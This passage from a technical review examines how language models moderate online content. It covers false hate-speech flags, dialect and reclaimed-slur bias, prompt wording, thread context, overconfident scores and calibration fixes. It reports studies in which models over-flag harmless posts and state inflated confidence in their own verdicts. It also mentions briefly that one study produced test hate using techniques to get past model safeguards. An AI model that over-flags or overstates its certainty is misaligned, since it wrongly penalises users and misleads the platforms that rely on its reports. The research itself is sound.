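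On two of the three collections, Llama-2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B flagged more statements as hateful than actually were, but this excess mostly disappeared on the third, ToxiGen. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the harmless statements in each collection. In ToxiGen, these tend to mention no group at all, or to mention a group without a troubling subject, as in a statement about Muslims who migrated in the 19th century. In the other two collections, harmless statements can mention a sensitive group and a sensitive topic together.

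This explanation rests on a comparison of whole collections, which differ in many other ways, and nobody edited the statements to test it. The effect also varies by model, since GPT-3.5 Turbo leaned slightly towards missing hate on the same material. A tester can check the explanation with four headlines that pair each of two events (vandals damage a home, volunteers repair a home) with each of two owners (black women, a retired couple). If the model flags only the headline about vandals and black women, the combination triggers the flag.

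### Topics that the model supplies itself

Models also flag harmless comments that mention no group. GPT-3.5 Turbo called the comment "Yes you are." toxic. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines what models associate with such comments, starting with offensive words, the commonly suspected cause of false alarms. GPT-4o flagged about half of the harmless comments that contained an offensive term and 7% of those that did not. But comments without such terms were far more common, so they still made up about 42% of its false alarms.

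Asking the model for its reasons did not help, because the answers were generic. Wang and colleagues therefore used an indirect method with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1-8B:

1. They collected short, harmless news comments without offensive terms that the model had wrongly flagged.
2. They asked the same model who had most likely written each comment, and in what situation.
3. They extracted 17 common topics from these imagined scenarios and added eight general ones about race, gender and political party.
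4. For each topic, they measured how close in meaning it was to the scenario and to the original comment. If the scenario was closer, the model had added the topic.
5. They took the share of comments where the scenario was closer and subtracted the share where the comment was closer.
6. They repeated this for comments the model had correctly cleared, and compared the two results.

Suppose that in 80% of false alarms the scenario the model imagines is closer to politics than the comment is, and in the other 20% it is further away. The index for false alarms is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If correctly cleared comments split evenly, their index is 0, and the contrast of 0.6 would show that the model imagines politics mainly when it wrongly flags a comment.

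Politics, debate and conspiracy had the strongest contrasts in all three models. The contrast was negative for education and mostly close to zero for racial topics. Republicans were more strongly linked to false alarms than Democrats were. GPT-4 Turbo raised fewer false alarms than the other two models, but added topics more strongly when it raised one.

The method shows only an association. The model generated the scenario in response to a separate prompt, so there is no evidence that it relied on a similar scenario when it classified the comment. It may also have generated political scenarios because politics is a likely topic on a news site, or because one of the three worked examples in the prompt mentioned a politician. The comparison with cleared comments accounts for both possibilities, but the flagged comments may have been more argumentative. The finding about GPT-4 Turbo is weaker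 still, because its 1,210 false alarms were not the same comments as the roughly 5,000 from each of the other models.

A more direct test would place the same short comments under a headline about an election and then under one about a flower show, and have both people and the model rate each version. If the election headline raises the model's flag rate much more than people's, the topic is affecting the model's verdicts.

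Language models do seem to flag political material often, but it is harder to establish how many of those flags are wrong. In *From Ground Trust to Truth* (2025), Yu, Yun and colleagues applied several methods to 9.28 million comments on Korean political news. Language models called roughly 80% of the comments offensive, while older classifiers trained on human labels called 55% to 63% offensive. The language models' share stayed about as high when one model argued both sides before deciding. The comments had no human labels, so the language models may have flagged too many or the older classifiers may have missed newer insults.

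### Post-training

Post-training could make a model more likely to flag harmless posts. Developers use post-training partly to stop models from producing harmful text, and a model that learns to avoid certain themes may also learn to flag them. Wang and colleagues suggest this as one source of the political associations, along with an uneven mix of topics in the original training text.

The kind of post-training may also affect how much abuse a model flags. Instruction tuning rewards a model for giving the requested answer, whereas training on human feedback often penalises anything that looks unsafe. Instruction tuning alone does not specifically penalise missed threats more than false alarms, so a model trained only that way might flag too little abuse, while one also trained on human feedback might flag too much.

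Human feedback can also pass the raters' language preferences on to a model. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train the main model. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) gave reward models paired texts in African American Language and mainstream white American English. The reward models matched human preferences less often on the African American Language texts, by 4 percentage points on average, and frequently scored those texts lower. The researchers did not test whether this bias affects moderation verdicts.

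Comparisons between finished models can't isolate the effect of post-training, because the models usually also differ in size, training text and developer. Hu's general-purpose models, for instance, erred in both directions. The clean test is to run the same posts through versions of one open model saved before and after each stage of training. Testers should use token probabilities, because a model not yet trained to follow instructions may not answer in the requested form. If the flag rate rises but the ranking of posts from least to most hateful stays the same, post-training has changed the model's threshold for flagging posts but not its interpretation of them.

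### A fixed idea of what counts as toxic

Even when a platform gives a model a written rule, the model may keep applying what it has already learned "toxic" usually means. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested this in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, using nine models, none newer than early 2025, and five collections of posts with different definitions of toxicity.

Each model was asked to explain in its own words what makes content toxic. Models whose explanation was closer to a collection's definition tended to be more accurate on that collection, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between collections. Models that were better at reproducing texts from a collection did not tend to be more accurate on it.

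The researchers then took the cases the models got wrong when the prompt merely named the task, and tried them again with definitions, labelled examples or automatically tuned prompts. This corrected only 34.8% of the errors, including about half of those made at a stated confidence of 0.6 to 0.7 but only a fifth of those made above 0.9. In a separate test, three rounds of correction, ending with a request to reconsider, fixed 18.7% of errors.

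Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of posts that the original labellers judged differently, and a prompt should not be expected to change those readings. When Casanova and colleagues repeated the test on a collection designed to reduce bias in the labels, every model still corrected fewer than half of its errors.

The models do respond to definitions. When Casanova and colleagues supplied a definition of hate speech from another collection, the models flagged too few posts under narrow definitions, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and too many under the broadest ones, by 9 to 13 points. Their average confidence stayed between 85% and 91%. Models seem to readily adjust how much they flag to suit the definition, but they seem much less able to correct individual misreadings. All nine models had been through post-training, so the study can't show at which stage they acquired their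 fixed ideas.

A tester can check whether a model relies on its own concept of what to flag by giving it a rule that explicitly excludes a familiar kind of post. For example, the rule might cover attacks on religious groups but allow insults to politicians. If the model still flags the insults, it is applying its own concept instead of the rule.

### The wording of the question

Controlled comparisons give little support to the idea that asking "Is this post hateful?" encourages a model to find hate because the question mentions only one possibility. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 77,788 harmless comments in two ways. When asked a yes-or-no question, it flagged 13.5% of them. When asked to rate toxicity from 1 to 5, it gave 6.5% of them a 4 or higher and 24.8% a 3 or higher. Whether the yes-or-no question produces more false flags than the rating therefore depends on which ratings count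 as toxic.

Naming both possibilities in the prompt did not reliably help either. Zhang and colleagues tried five prompts, and Llama-2-7B over-flagged most when asked to fill a blank with "hateful" or "neutral". It was most balanced when asked for an explanation along with its answer, but no prompt was best for all three models.

Yes-or-no questions may even make models more likely to answer "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, rephrased two-option choices as yes-or-no questions for five models and nine sets of legal texts, and concludes that the models were biased towards "no" in English. But part of the effect may be that models favour whichever option comes first in a list. In the original wording, Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option 2,915 times. It endorsed that option 2,279 times when asked whether it agreed with it, and only 1,390 times when asked whether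 it disagreed, where answering "no" meant endorsing it. All five models endorsed the first option less often under both yes-or-no wordings than they had chosen it in the original.

The concept named in the question matters more. Yue had Claude Haiku 5.5 judge Reddit and Gab conversations that people had labelled for hate speech. Haiku answered one question about toxicity and another about hate speech. The miss rates below follow from the published flag rates and the share of hateful comments in each collection.

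| Collection | Question | Non-hateful comments flagged | Hateful comments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Toxicity | 33.1% | about 5% |
| Reddit | Hate speech | 5.8% | about 56% |
| Gab | Toxicity | 37.5% | about 2% |
| Gab | Hate speech | 12.6% | about 22% |

Models may be right about many of the extra posts they flag when asked about toxicity, because an insult can be toxic without being hateful. A platform overinterprets these verdicts when it uses them as evidence that the author hates a group.

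One way to test a prompt is to ask whether each post breaks the rule, then whether it complies, and then to offer both answers in each order. The verdict on a post should stay the same across all four versions. If it changes, the prompt's wording is determining the answer rather than the post's text.

### A post without its thread

Recognising quotation or irony in a post often requires seeing the message it replies to. Someone who writes "Sure, they're all criminals" is insulting a group if they agree with the previous message, but mocking the insult if they disagree. Yet most detection systems judge each comment alone, according to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026).

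People judge replies very differently when they can see the thread. Two groups of raters had labelled the 9,903 replies to news comments that Yue draws on. The group that saw only the replies called 7.2% of them toxic, while the group that also saw the comments being answered called 1.2% toxic. Some of the gap may come from using different raters, but it suggests that many replies that seem toxic alone don't seem toxic in context.

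Models may use the thread in different ways. Haiku raised more false alarms deep in threads, and it also sometimes judged a reply by comparison with a toxic parent comment. Without the parent, it flagged 68% of toxic replies to toxic comments and 65% of toxic replies to civil ones. With the parent, it flagged 69% and 73% of the same replies, so it became less likely to flag a toxic reply to a toxic comment than one to a civil comment.

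The kind of context also matters. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) notes that in earlier work, adding generic context often had no effect on classifiers or made them worse. Selected context, such as article titles and earlier replies, improved their F1 scores by 2 to 6 points. The context test described earlier also works for threads if the tester pairs one reply with two parent comments that give it opposite meanings, as in the example about criminals.

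### A post without its speaker

A post shown without its context may also give no sign of who wrote it, so the model has to interpret a dialect or a slur without knowing whether it is ordinary speech for the author. Older classifiers learned a bias against dialect from their training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes 2019 research in which models were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Human bias contributed to such labels. In a later study, raters with more racist beliefs were more likely to call the dialect toxic.

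Score differences between dialects are easy to misread because the texts may also differ in content. In *How AI Fails* (2025), an older classifier gave a sample of African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of a standard English sample, but the messages in the two samples were not matched. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses a better design, with pairs of tweets that express the same intent in each dialect. Language models associated the African American versions with more negative traits, and the difference grew when both versions were presented together. Naming the dialect made the bias worse for some traits. The study measured judgements about traits, not moderation verdicts, so testers should run the same kind of pairs through their own prompt. They should first have speakers of the dialect confirm that the meanings match,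 then submit each version separately, as a platform would.

Reclaimed slurs are an even harder case. Chance and Chang compared eight systems' judgements with those of community members on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Agreement beyond chance was low, with kappas from −0.10 to 0.30 for the three slurs together, and was lowest for the slur reclaimed by Black communities. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, and only after the prompt defined both uses.

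The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, because the annotators assumed that each post's author belonged to the community, while the basic prompt gave the models only a definition of the task. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* also reports agreement among its annotators of only 0.06 to 0.21, where 1 is perfect. Some of what looks like overinterpretation is therefore real disagreement about the posts.

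In the same study, Perspective API's scores for two of the three slurs were closer to the judgements people made when they imagined an outsider as the author. In effect, the scorer treated unknown authors as outsiders. Guessing the author's identity from the text does not easily fix this. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) gave their system a model's estimate of whether an author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community, but the system did no better than a standard classifier on Italian and Spanish posts.

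### Hate that models miss

Models also read too little into posts. In *Sheep's Skin, Wolf's Deeds* (2025), Zeng, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o often misinterpreted hate expressed through metaphor, and that the guard models ShieldGemma and Llama Guard often classified it as harmless. The researchers generated this material with language models, using techniques meant to bypass the models' safeguards, so the results show a weakness but not how often people exploit it in real posts. Chance and Chang found a similar failure in posts written by people, where OpenAI's moderation system gave many derogatory uses of a slur against women a hate score near zero.

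When a model fails to flag a coded post, it may not have decoded the metaphor, or it may have decoded it and judged the message acceptable. Submitting each coded post along with a plain paraphrase of it can distinguish the two. If the model flags only the paraphrase, it failed to decode the original. If it clears both, the problem lies in the rule or the threshold.

### Can one change reduce both errors?

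Many remedies for overinterpretation make a model less likely to flag anything, including harmful content. When Yue replaced "you" with third-person words throughout a large sample of comments, Haiku flagged 15.8% of harmless comments, down from 18.8%, but it also flagged fewer of the toxic ones, 60.7% instead of 65.0%. The narrow definitions in Casanova's tests and the hate-speech question in Yue's also led models to miss more harmful content.

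Chance and Chang amended ShieldGemma's policy to state that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, and the F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang think the amendment lowered scores generally, which increases the risk of missing real abuse. The larger drop for reclaimed posts suggests that it also helped the model distinguish the two uses slightly better, but not enough to remove that risk.

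Telling a model not to overinterpret can backfire. When Yue told Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic, the excess rise in its flags deeper in threads grew by 0.26 percentage points per level, from a baseline of 1.24. Letting the model reason at length before answering added 0.83 points.

A change can reduce both errors if it helps the model tell harmful posts from harmless ones, and some changes do this a little. Giving Gemma 2 definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use corrected more verdicts than it spoiled for all three slurs, although the definitions made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. In Casanova's tests, supplying the right definition raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. Relevant context should help more, since it changes human judgements so much, but Haiku's results show that a model may not use it well.

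Testers should try each fix on the same set of posts, which should include harmless mentions of sensitive groups, reclaimed slurs, open abuse and coded hate. If a fix reduces false alarms but increases misses, they should check whether raising the threshold on the original scores would have the same effect. If it would, the fix has not made the model better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones.

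## Why confidence runs ahead of the evidence

Whether a model's confidence exceeds its accuracy can depend on how developers trained it, whether it is rating its own answer, how hard the case is, and which answers the prompt allows. Most research on these factors uses questions with known answers, such as science quizzes, rather than online posts.

| Suspected cause | What the best evidence compares | Tested on social content? |
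|---|---|---|
| Post-training | The same models before and after it | No |
| Rating its own answer | The same answer, shown as the model's or as the user's | No |
| Confidence that varies too little with difficulty | The same question with a wider or narrower margin for error | Only indirectly |
| Training towards single right answers | Differently trained models built on the same base | Yes, on hate speech and emotions |
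| Too few answer options | The same sentences with two labels or three | Yes, on ableist speech |

The tests of difficulty, answer options and the model's own answers change little else besides the supposed cause. The evidence on post-training and single right answers isolates the cause less well, because post-training changes many things at once and the evidence on single right answers comes from comparing separately trained models.

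### How training can penalise doubt

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in existing text. It predicts best when the probability it gives each word matches how often that word follows. If people called 60% of a group of similar posts "hateful", the best probability to give "hateful" for a post in that group is 0.6.

Post-training rewards whole answers instead. Suppose developers give one point for matching the recorded label and nothing otherwise. A model that answers "hateful" with probability *q*, and "not hateful" the rest of the time, earns on average

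0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*

If "hateful" is the right label 60% of the time, always answering "hateful" earns an average reward of 0.60. Answering "hateful" 60% of the time to match the evidence (*q* = 0.6) earns 0.52, and "cannot tell" earns nothing. This reward pushes token confidence and sampling agreement towards 1, though accuracy stays at 60%. It doesn't directly affect stated confidence, because nobody scores that number.

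Human ratings can penalise doubt in another way. If raters prefer firm answers, a reward model trained on their ratings may score firm answers higher whether or not they are right. "This is hateful" would then score higher than "this may be hateful, depending on who 'they' are", even when "they" does not refer to people. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports that Leng and colleagues (2025) found such a bias towards confident answers in reward models.

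Sanz-Guerrero's team measured the overall effect of post-training on six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. These are averages of the published results:

| Version of the model | Accuracy | Calibration error, token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 68% | 0.06 |
| After post-training, same plain prompt | 72% | 0.19 |
| After post-training, in chat format | 73% | 0.22 |

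Post-training made the models more accurate but much worse calibrated. The chat format, which separates the user's turns from the model's, added a little more calibration error, but it can't explain most of the change because the plain prompt was the same before and after post-training. Post-training combines several kinds of training, and the experiment does not show which of them made calibration worse.

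Post-training, too, is only part of the explanation. When the researchers asked models for a percentage instead of reading token probabilities, the average calibration error was already 0.39 before post-training and rose to 0.61 after it, in chat format. Some post-trained models, including versions of Claude, were underconfident in some of the tests described below.

### More confidence in its own answers

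Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have given it. They took a question and one of its four options, and presented the option either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Then they asked how likely it was to be correct. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own:

| Measure of confidence | Average increase, six open models | Increase, GPT-5.2 |
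|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Stated percentage | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Choice on a scale from "very low" to "very high" | 0.27 | 0.22 |

The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, so three quarters of these answers were wrong, and the model would not have chosen most of them. The increase in confidence therefore doesn't depend on the model having had good reasons for the answer. Deference to the user doesn't explain it either, because that would have raised confidence in the user's version instead.

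The comparison is imperfect because one prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". The effect also varied a lot between models, with the stated percentage rising by only 0.015 for Llama 3.1 70B but by 0.354 for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. The models were overconfident even about the user's answers. Their confidence in the four options should have added up to 100%, but it totalled between 135% and 243%, depending on the measure.

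*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from 2024. Each model estimated how many questions in a set of ten it could get right, either after answering them or without answering them. On expert-level physics, GPT-4o's calibration error was 0.32 when it answered first and 0.21 when it didn't, while Claude 3 Sonnet's was 0.65 and 0.17. On some easy subjects, however, calibration was worse when the models didn't answer the questions.

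A model's earlier answers can have a similar influence over a longer exchange. Fong and colleagues cite *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) as finding that a model's previous answers increase its confidence. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, Cao and colleagues) studies the tendency to favour an option because one has already chosen it. The rising certainty in MentalLoom fits this pattern, but the user's repeated requests could also explain it.

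Sanz-Guerrero's team and Xu's team both used questions with known answers, and Sanz-Guerrero's team leaves open whether the bias extends to subjective tasks. This matters because many moderation systems ask for a verdict and a confidence score in one conversation. A tester could show a model the same post and verdict twice, once as the model's own earlier decision and once as another reviewer's, and ask both times, "How likely is this verdict to be correct?"

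### What stated confidence measures

A model's stated confidence may partly measure something other than its chance of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know", a choice it had not been told about when it gave its rating.

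For four models that do not reason at length, stated confidence predicted whether the model would later give or withhold its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The median difference in AUROC was 0.20 when confidence was stated as a percentage and 0.13 when it was stated on a scale of labelled grades, but only 0.02 for token confidence. Withholding every answer below some confidence threshold could produce such a difference by itself, so Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision but barely predicted correctness.

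A moderation model's "95%" may therefore partly reflect how strongly the model tends to give that label. Reiter and colleagues' results on tweets suggest the same: a model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether it would repeat its label than of whether a person would agree with it. This describes what the score measures, but doesn't show which part of training caused it.

### The hard-easy effect

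People tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. The effect appears whenever confidence varies less than accuracy. Suppose a model's confidence always falls halfway between 0.75 and its true chance of being right. When that chance is 0.95, its confidence is 0.85, which is too low, and when the chance is 0.55, its confidence is 0.65, which is too high.

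*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study of 11 models, the newest from 2025, found average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79% across all its tests. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where they got 59% right, but all except the smallest were underconfident on school science questions and reading comprehension. The comparison between tests was made after the fact, and logic problems differ from science questions in more than difficulty, so difficulty may not fully explain the result.

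The study therefore includes a task in which only the difficulty changes. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model estimates their age at death and the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. Official life tables supply the true probability.

| Allowed error | Average confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
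| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

This is good evidence that difficulty itself causes the pattern, at least on this task. Reasoning models were much less affected. When the best achievable chance of success fell by 10 percentage points, overconfidence rose by about 1.7 points for reasoning models and 7.3 points for other models.

Language models' overconfidence on hard material is better supported than their underconfidence on easy material, which depends more on the model and the test. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.20 on standard tasks to 0.42 on hard ones. Only Claude was underconfident on the standard tasks, by a small margin. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Haiku were overconfident every time they predicted their own performance, while Claude Sonnet was underconfident.

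### Do ambiguous posts behave like hard questions?

In some tests, models' confidence changes little with the difficulty of the case. On tweets that split labellers three to two, the models tested by Lu and colleagues matched the majority much less often than on tweets with more agreement, but their answers were almost as steady. On hate speech, the older Llama-2-7B's stated confidence stayed low even on an easy collection.

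But more skill may not help with an ambiguous post as it does with a hard logic problem, because no model can work out from the street post alone who "they" are. The life-expectancy task is a closer comparison, because nobody can know when a particular person died, and even the best possible guesses would succeed only 57% of the time on average. However, that task's prompt indicates how hard the question is by stating the allowed error, while an ambiguous post contains no indication that readers will disagree about it.

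In the closest experiment, Sadi and colleagues removed the subject from factual questions, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The five models asked for clarification or declined in about a third of cases. When they did answer, their error rate rose from 39% to 52%, but they stated an assumption or mentioned the missing information in only 6% of those answers. As with harder questions, accuracy fell while the wording hardly changed. The researchers coded hedges but did not collect confidence scores, so the result may not hold for stated or token confidence.

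Real disagreement among readers needs separate treatment, because a model can be justifiably confident in a policy label even when readers are split. A tester could measure how ambiguity affects confidence by taking posts that one line of context makes clear and comparing the model's accuracy and confidence with and without that line. If accuracy falls without the context but confidence stays the same, the model is treating the ambiguous version as if it were clear.

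### Training towards one right answer

Reasoning models usually learn from problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Ni and colleagues tested whether this makes them worse at predicting how people will disagree. Their 60 set-ups combined:

- three kinds of reasoning: models trained on human feedback that answered directly, the same models prompted to reason step by step, and models trained to reason towards checkable answers
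- five model sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters
- prompts with and without five worked examples
- two ways to get a predicted annotator share: asking for a percentage, or sampling repeated answers

They applied these to five datasets: hate speech on Gab, three judgements about emotion in posts, and preferences between chatbot replies. For each, they used 1,000 random items and 200 on which at least a third of annotators had disagreed with the majority. All prompts included annotation guidelines and an instruction to consider possible disagreement.

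On the highly disputed items, the reasoning-trained models came closer to the real annotator share in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. The table gives the average distance from that share when the models output a percentage and were given no worked examples. Lower is better.

| Highly disputed items | Human feedback, direct answer | Human feedback, step by step | Reasoning-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
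| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |
| Preference between replies | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |

On average, the reasoning-trained models did better than the 18% suggests. They did worse than the step-by-step models on every dataset, with or without worked examples, but better than the direct answers in five of the ten averages, including both for hate speech. On random items, they had the smaller distance in 62% of comparisons, so their weakness is specific to items people disagree about.

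No method did well on the disputed items. The minority always made up at least a third, so predicting 0.5 every time would miss the real share by at most 0.167. Every average error in the table is larger than that, although the models did not know that all these items were disputed.

Step-by-step prompting helped the models trained on human feedback in 70% of comparisons on disputed items and 72% on random ones. Forcing the reasoning-trained models to think longer rarely made a significant difference. Worked examples improved results on random hate-speech items but worsened them on preferences between replies. Larger models were clearly better at predicting the majority label, but only slightly better on disputed items. On random hate-speech posts, a small classifier trained on people's labels tracked disagreement better than any prompted model (variance correlation of 0.55, against 0.46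 for the best prompted model).

The reward calculation above suggests why training on single right answers could have this effect. Rewarding only the recorded answer gives a model no incentive to track how many people would answer differently. Ni and colleagues looked for signs of this in 40 cases where DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its counterpart V3 disagreed most. R1's reasoning usually assumed that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way. For example, it did not treat "the left" as a protected group, whereas V3's reasoning allowed for the possibility that people on the left might take offence.

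That explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers chose those cases because the two models disagreed on them, and a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its prediction. The four smaller "reasoning-trained" models had learned by imitating R1's output, not by being rewarded for checkable answers. Only the comparison between direct and step-by-step answers changes the prompt while keeping the model the same.

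Predicting other people's labels is also a different task from rating confidence in one's own verdict. Reasoning models had better calibrated confidence on the life-expectancy task, which has a correct probability, but Bachar and colleagues found that writing out the reasoning inflated confidence in content moderation.

### When "cannot tell" is not an option

A prompt can also produce a confident verdict by excluding "cannot tell" as an answer. Suppose a model that may answer freely gives "cannot tell" a probability of 0.60, "flag" 0.30 and "leave up" 0.10. If the prompt allows only the last two, and their probabilities keep the same proportions, token confidence in "flag" becomes 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. The platform receives a flag at 75% confidence, even though the model's most probable answer was "cannot tell". A model with no such doubt and a three-to-one preference for flagging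 would produce the same score.

*Beyond Keywords* (2025) tested four models on detecting ableist speech about autistic people. The models labelled sentences as ableist or not ableist, with or without a third label for uncertain or irrelevant cases. Without the third label, DeepSeek and Gemma 2 called more sentences "not ableist", and DeepSeek in particular became more consistent between runs. A forced choice can therefore turn doubt into a "not ableist" label as well as an "ableist" one, and agreement between runs then makes the "not ableist" label look more certain.

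The study recommends two labels, because the models seemed to use "uncertain" and "not ableist" interchangeably and gave nearly identical reasons for both. But the third label covered both uncertainty and irrelevance, which may have made it hard to apply. Using fewer labels can also make a model more consistent without making it more accurate, because its answers have fewer ways to differ.

A model can give a firm answer even when "none of the above" is available and correct. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on selection problems, some of which had no solution. No model chose "none of the above" when a solution existed. When none existed, GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3%. These were not moderation tasks.

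An "unknown" answer isn't always a sign of real uncertainty. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) includes a follow-up prompt that removes the "unknown" option and tells the model to choose again. Because the prompt also urges the model to pay more attention, a correct second answer could be due to that instruction as well as to the missing option.

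Forced choice does not explain every firm social judgement either. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, GPT-4o still tended to infer competence from faces when it gave nine-point ratings instead of choosing between two options. However, the prompts told the model to rely on its instincts when uncertain.

Testers can measure the effect on their own posts by changing only the answer format. They could first offer "breaks the rule" and "does not break the rule", then add a third option, "the text does not settle this". Another version could follow the hate-speech prompt in *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), which has the model divide its probability between "yes", "no" and "unclear". If the model chooses the third option for a post but gives an answer 0.9 confidence in the two-option version, the two-option format is hiding doubt that the model can express.

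## Correcting the confidence scores

If a model's confidence scores are predictably too high, a team can correct them without changing the model by converting each score with a formula fitted to past verdicts. This takes little effort and works well on posts that resemble the ones used for fitting. However, it adjusts only the score, and the right adjustment depends on how common harmful posts are and which group's posts the model is judging.

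### Temperature scaling

The simplest formula has one adjustable number, the temperature *T*. The arithmetic is the same as in the setting that makes a model's word choices more or less random, but here it applies only to the score. If *p* is the token confidence in the chosen one of two labels, the corrected confidence is

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*)), where *z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Suppose a model with a temperature of 6.2 flags a post with 0.99 confidence. Then *z* = ln(0.99 / 0.01) = 4.60, and *z*/*T* = 0.74. The corrected confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.74)) = 0.68.

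To find *T*, a team needs token probabilities and a set of labelled posts that the model did not train on. The penalty for each post is −ln(probability given to the right label), and the team picks the *T* with the lowest average penalty. A wrong verdict has a penalty of 4.6 at a confidence of 0.99 and 1.1 at 0.68, while a right verdict has a penalty of 0.01 at 0.99 and 0.39 at 0.68. The best temperature is higher for models that make more errors at high confidence.

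Hu fitted one temperature to each general-purpose model on half of the Safety-Flag items (about 700) and measured calibration error on the other half. The table gives averages over 20 random splits.

| Model | Temperature | Calibration error before | After | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 2.8-fold |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 6.0-fold |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 3.5-fold |
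| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 5.0-fold |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 4.1-fold |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 3.2-fold |

All six temperatures are above 1, so they all lower confidence. Llama still has the largest error after scaling, probably because a single temperature rescales flags and clearances in the same way. By Hu's error rates, about 52% of Llama's flags and 66% of its clearances were right. Platt scaling both rescales *z* and adds a constant to it, so it can lower the confidence of flags while raising that of clearances.

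### What a temperature leaves unchanged

Dividing *z* by a positive number never changes its sign, so a label with a probability above 0.5 stays above 0.5 and every verdict stays the same. The false alarm and miss rates therefore don't change, and Llama still flags 85% of harmless items after correction. The division also keeps the order of cases, so the two ranking measures, AUROC and AURC, stay the same. At a temperature of 6.2, for example, scores of 0.99 and 0.999 become 0.68 and 0.75, and the second post still ranks above the first.

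Temperature scaling can't correct an unsupported interpretation either. Suppose a model flags the post about "they" moving in on the street with a confidence of 0.99, and its explanation is that the author hates immigrants. Correction lowers the score to 0.68 but leaves the explanation unchanged. The new score means that about 68% of verdicts with that score are right, which could be true even if every explanation included an invented motive. The formula also gives the same result for any two posts with the same raw score, even if one is a plain insult and the other may not be about people.

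### Corrections that need no labels

Some models favour one label even when the prompt is blank. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested guard models in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* by replacing the user's prompt with a single space. WildGuard gave "safe" a probability of 99.5%, the first Llama Guard 75.5%, and one version of Aegis 29.4%.

Contextual calibration treats Llama Guard's preference for "safe" on a blank input as a bias and divides it out. If the model gives a real prompt 0.60 for "safe" and 0.40 for "unsafe", dividing by the probabilities for the blank input gives 0.60 / 0.755 = 0.79 and 0.40 / 0.245 = 1.63. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.33 for "safe" and 0.67 for "unsafe", so the verdict changes to "unsafe". Temperature scaling cannot change the verdict in this way.

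Batch calibration replaces the blank input with the model's average prediction over a batch of unlabelled real posts. This is risky on a platform where nearly all posts are harmless. The average then leans towards "safe" because most of the posts are safe, but dividing by it corrects for that lean as if it were a bias in the model.

### Isotonic regression

A single temperature assumes that confidence is wrong in the same way at every level. Isotonic regression drops that assumption and replaces each score with the accuracy observed near it, on the one condition that a higher score never maps to a lower value. Suppose a team has 300 labelled verdicts:

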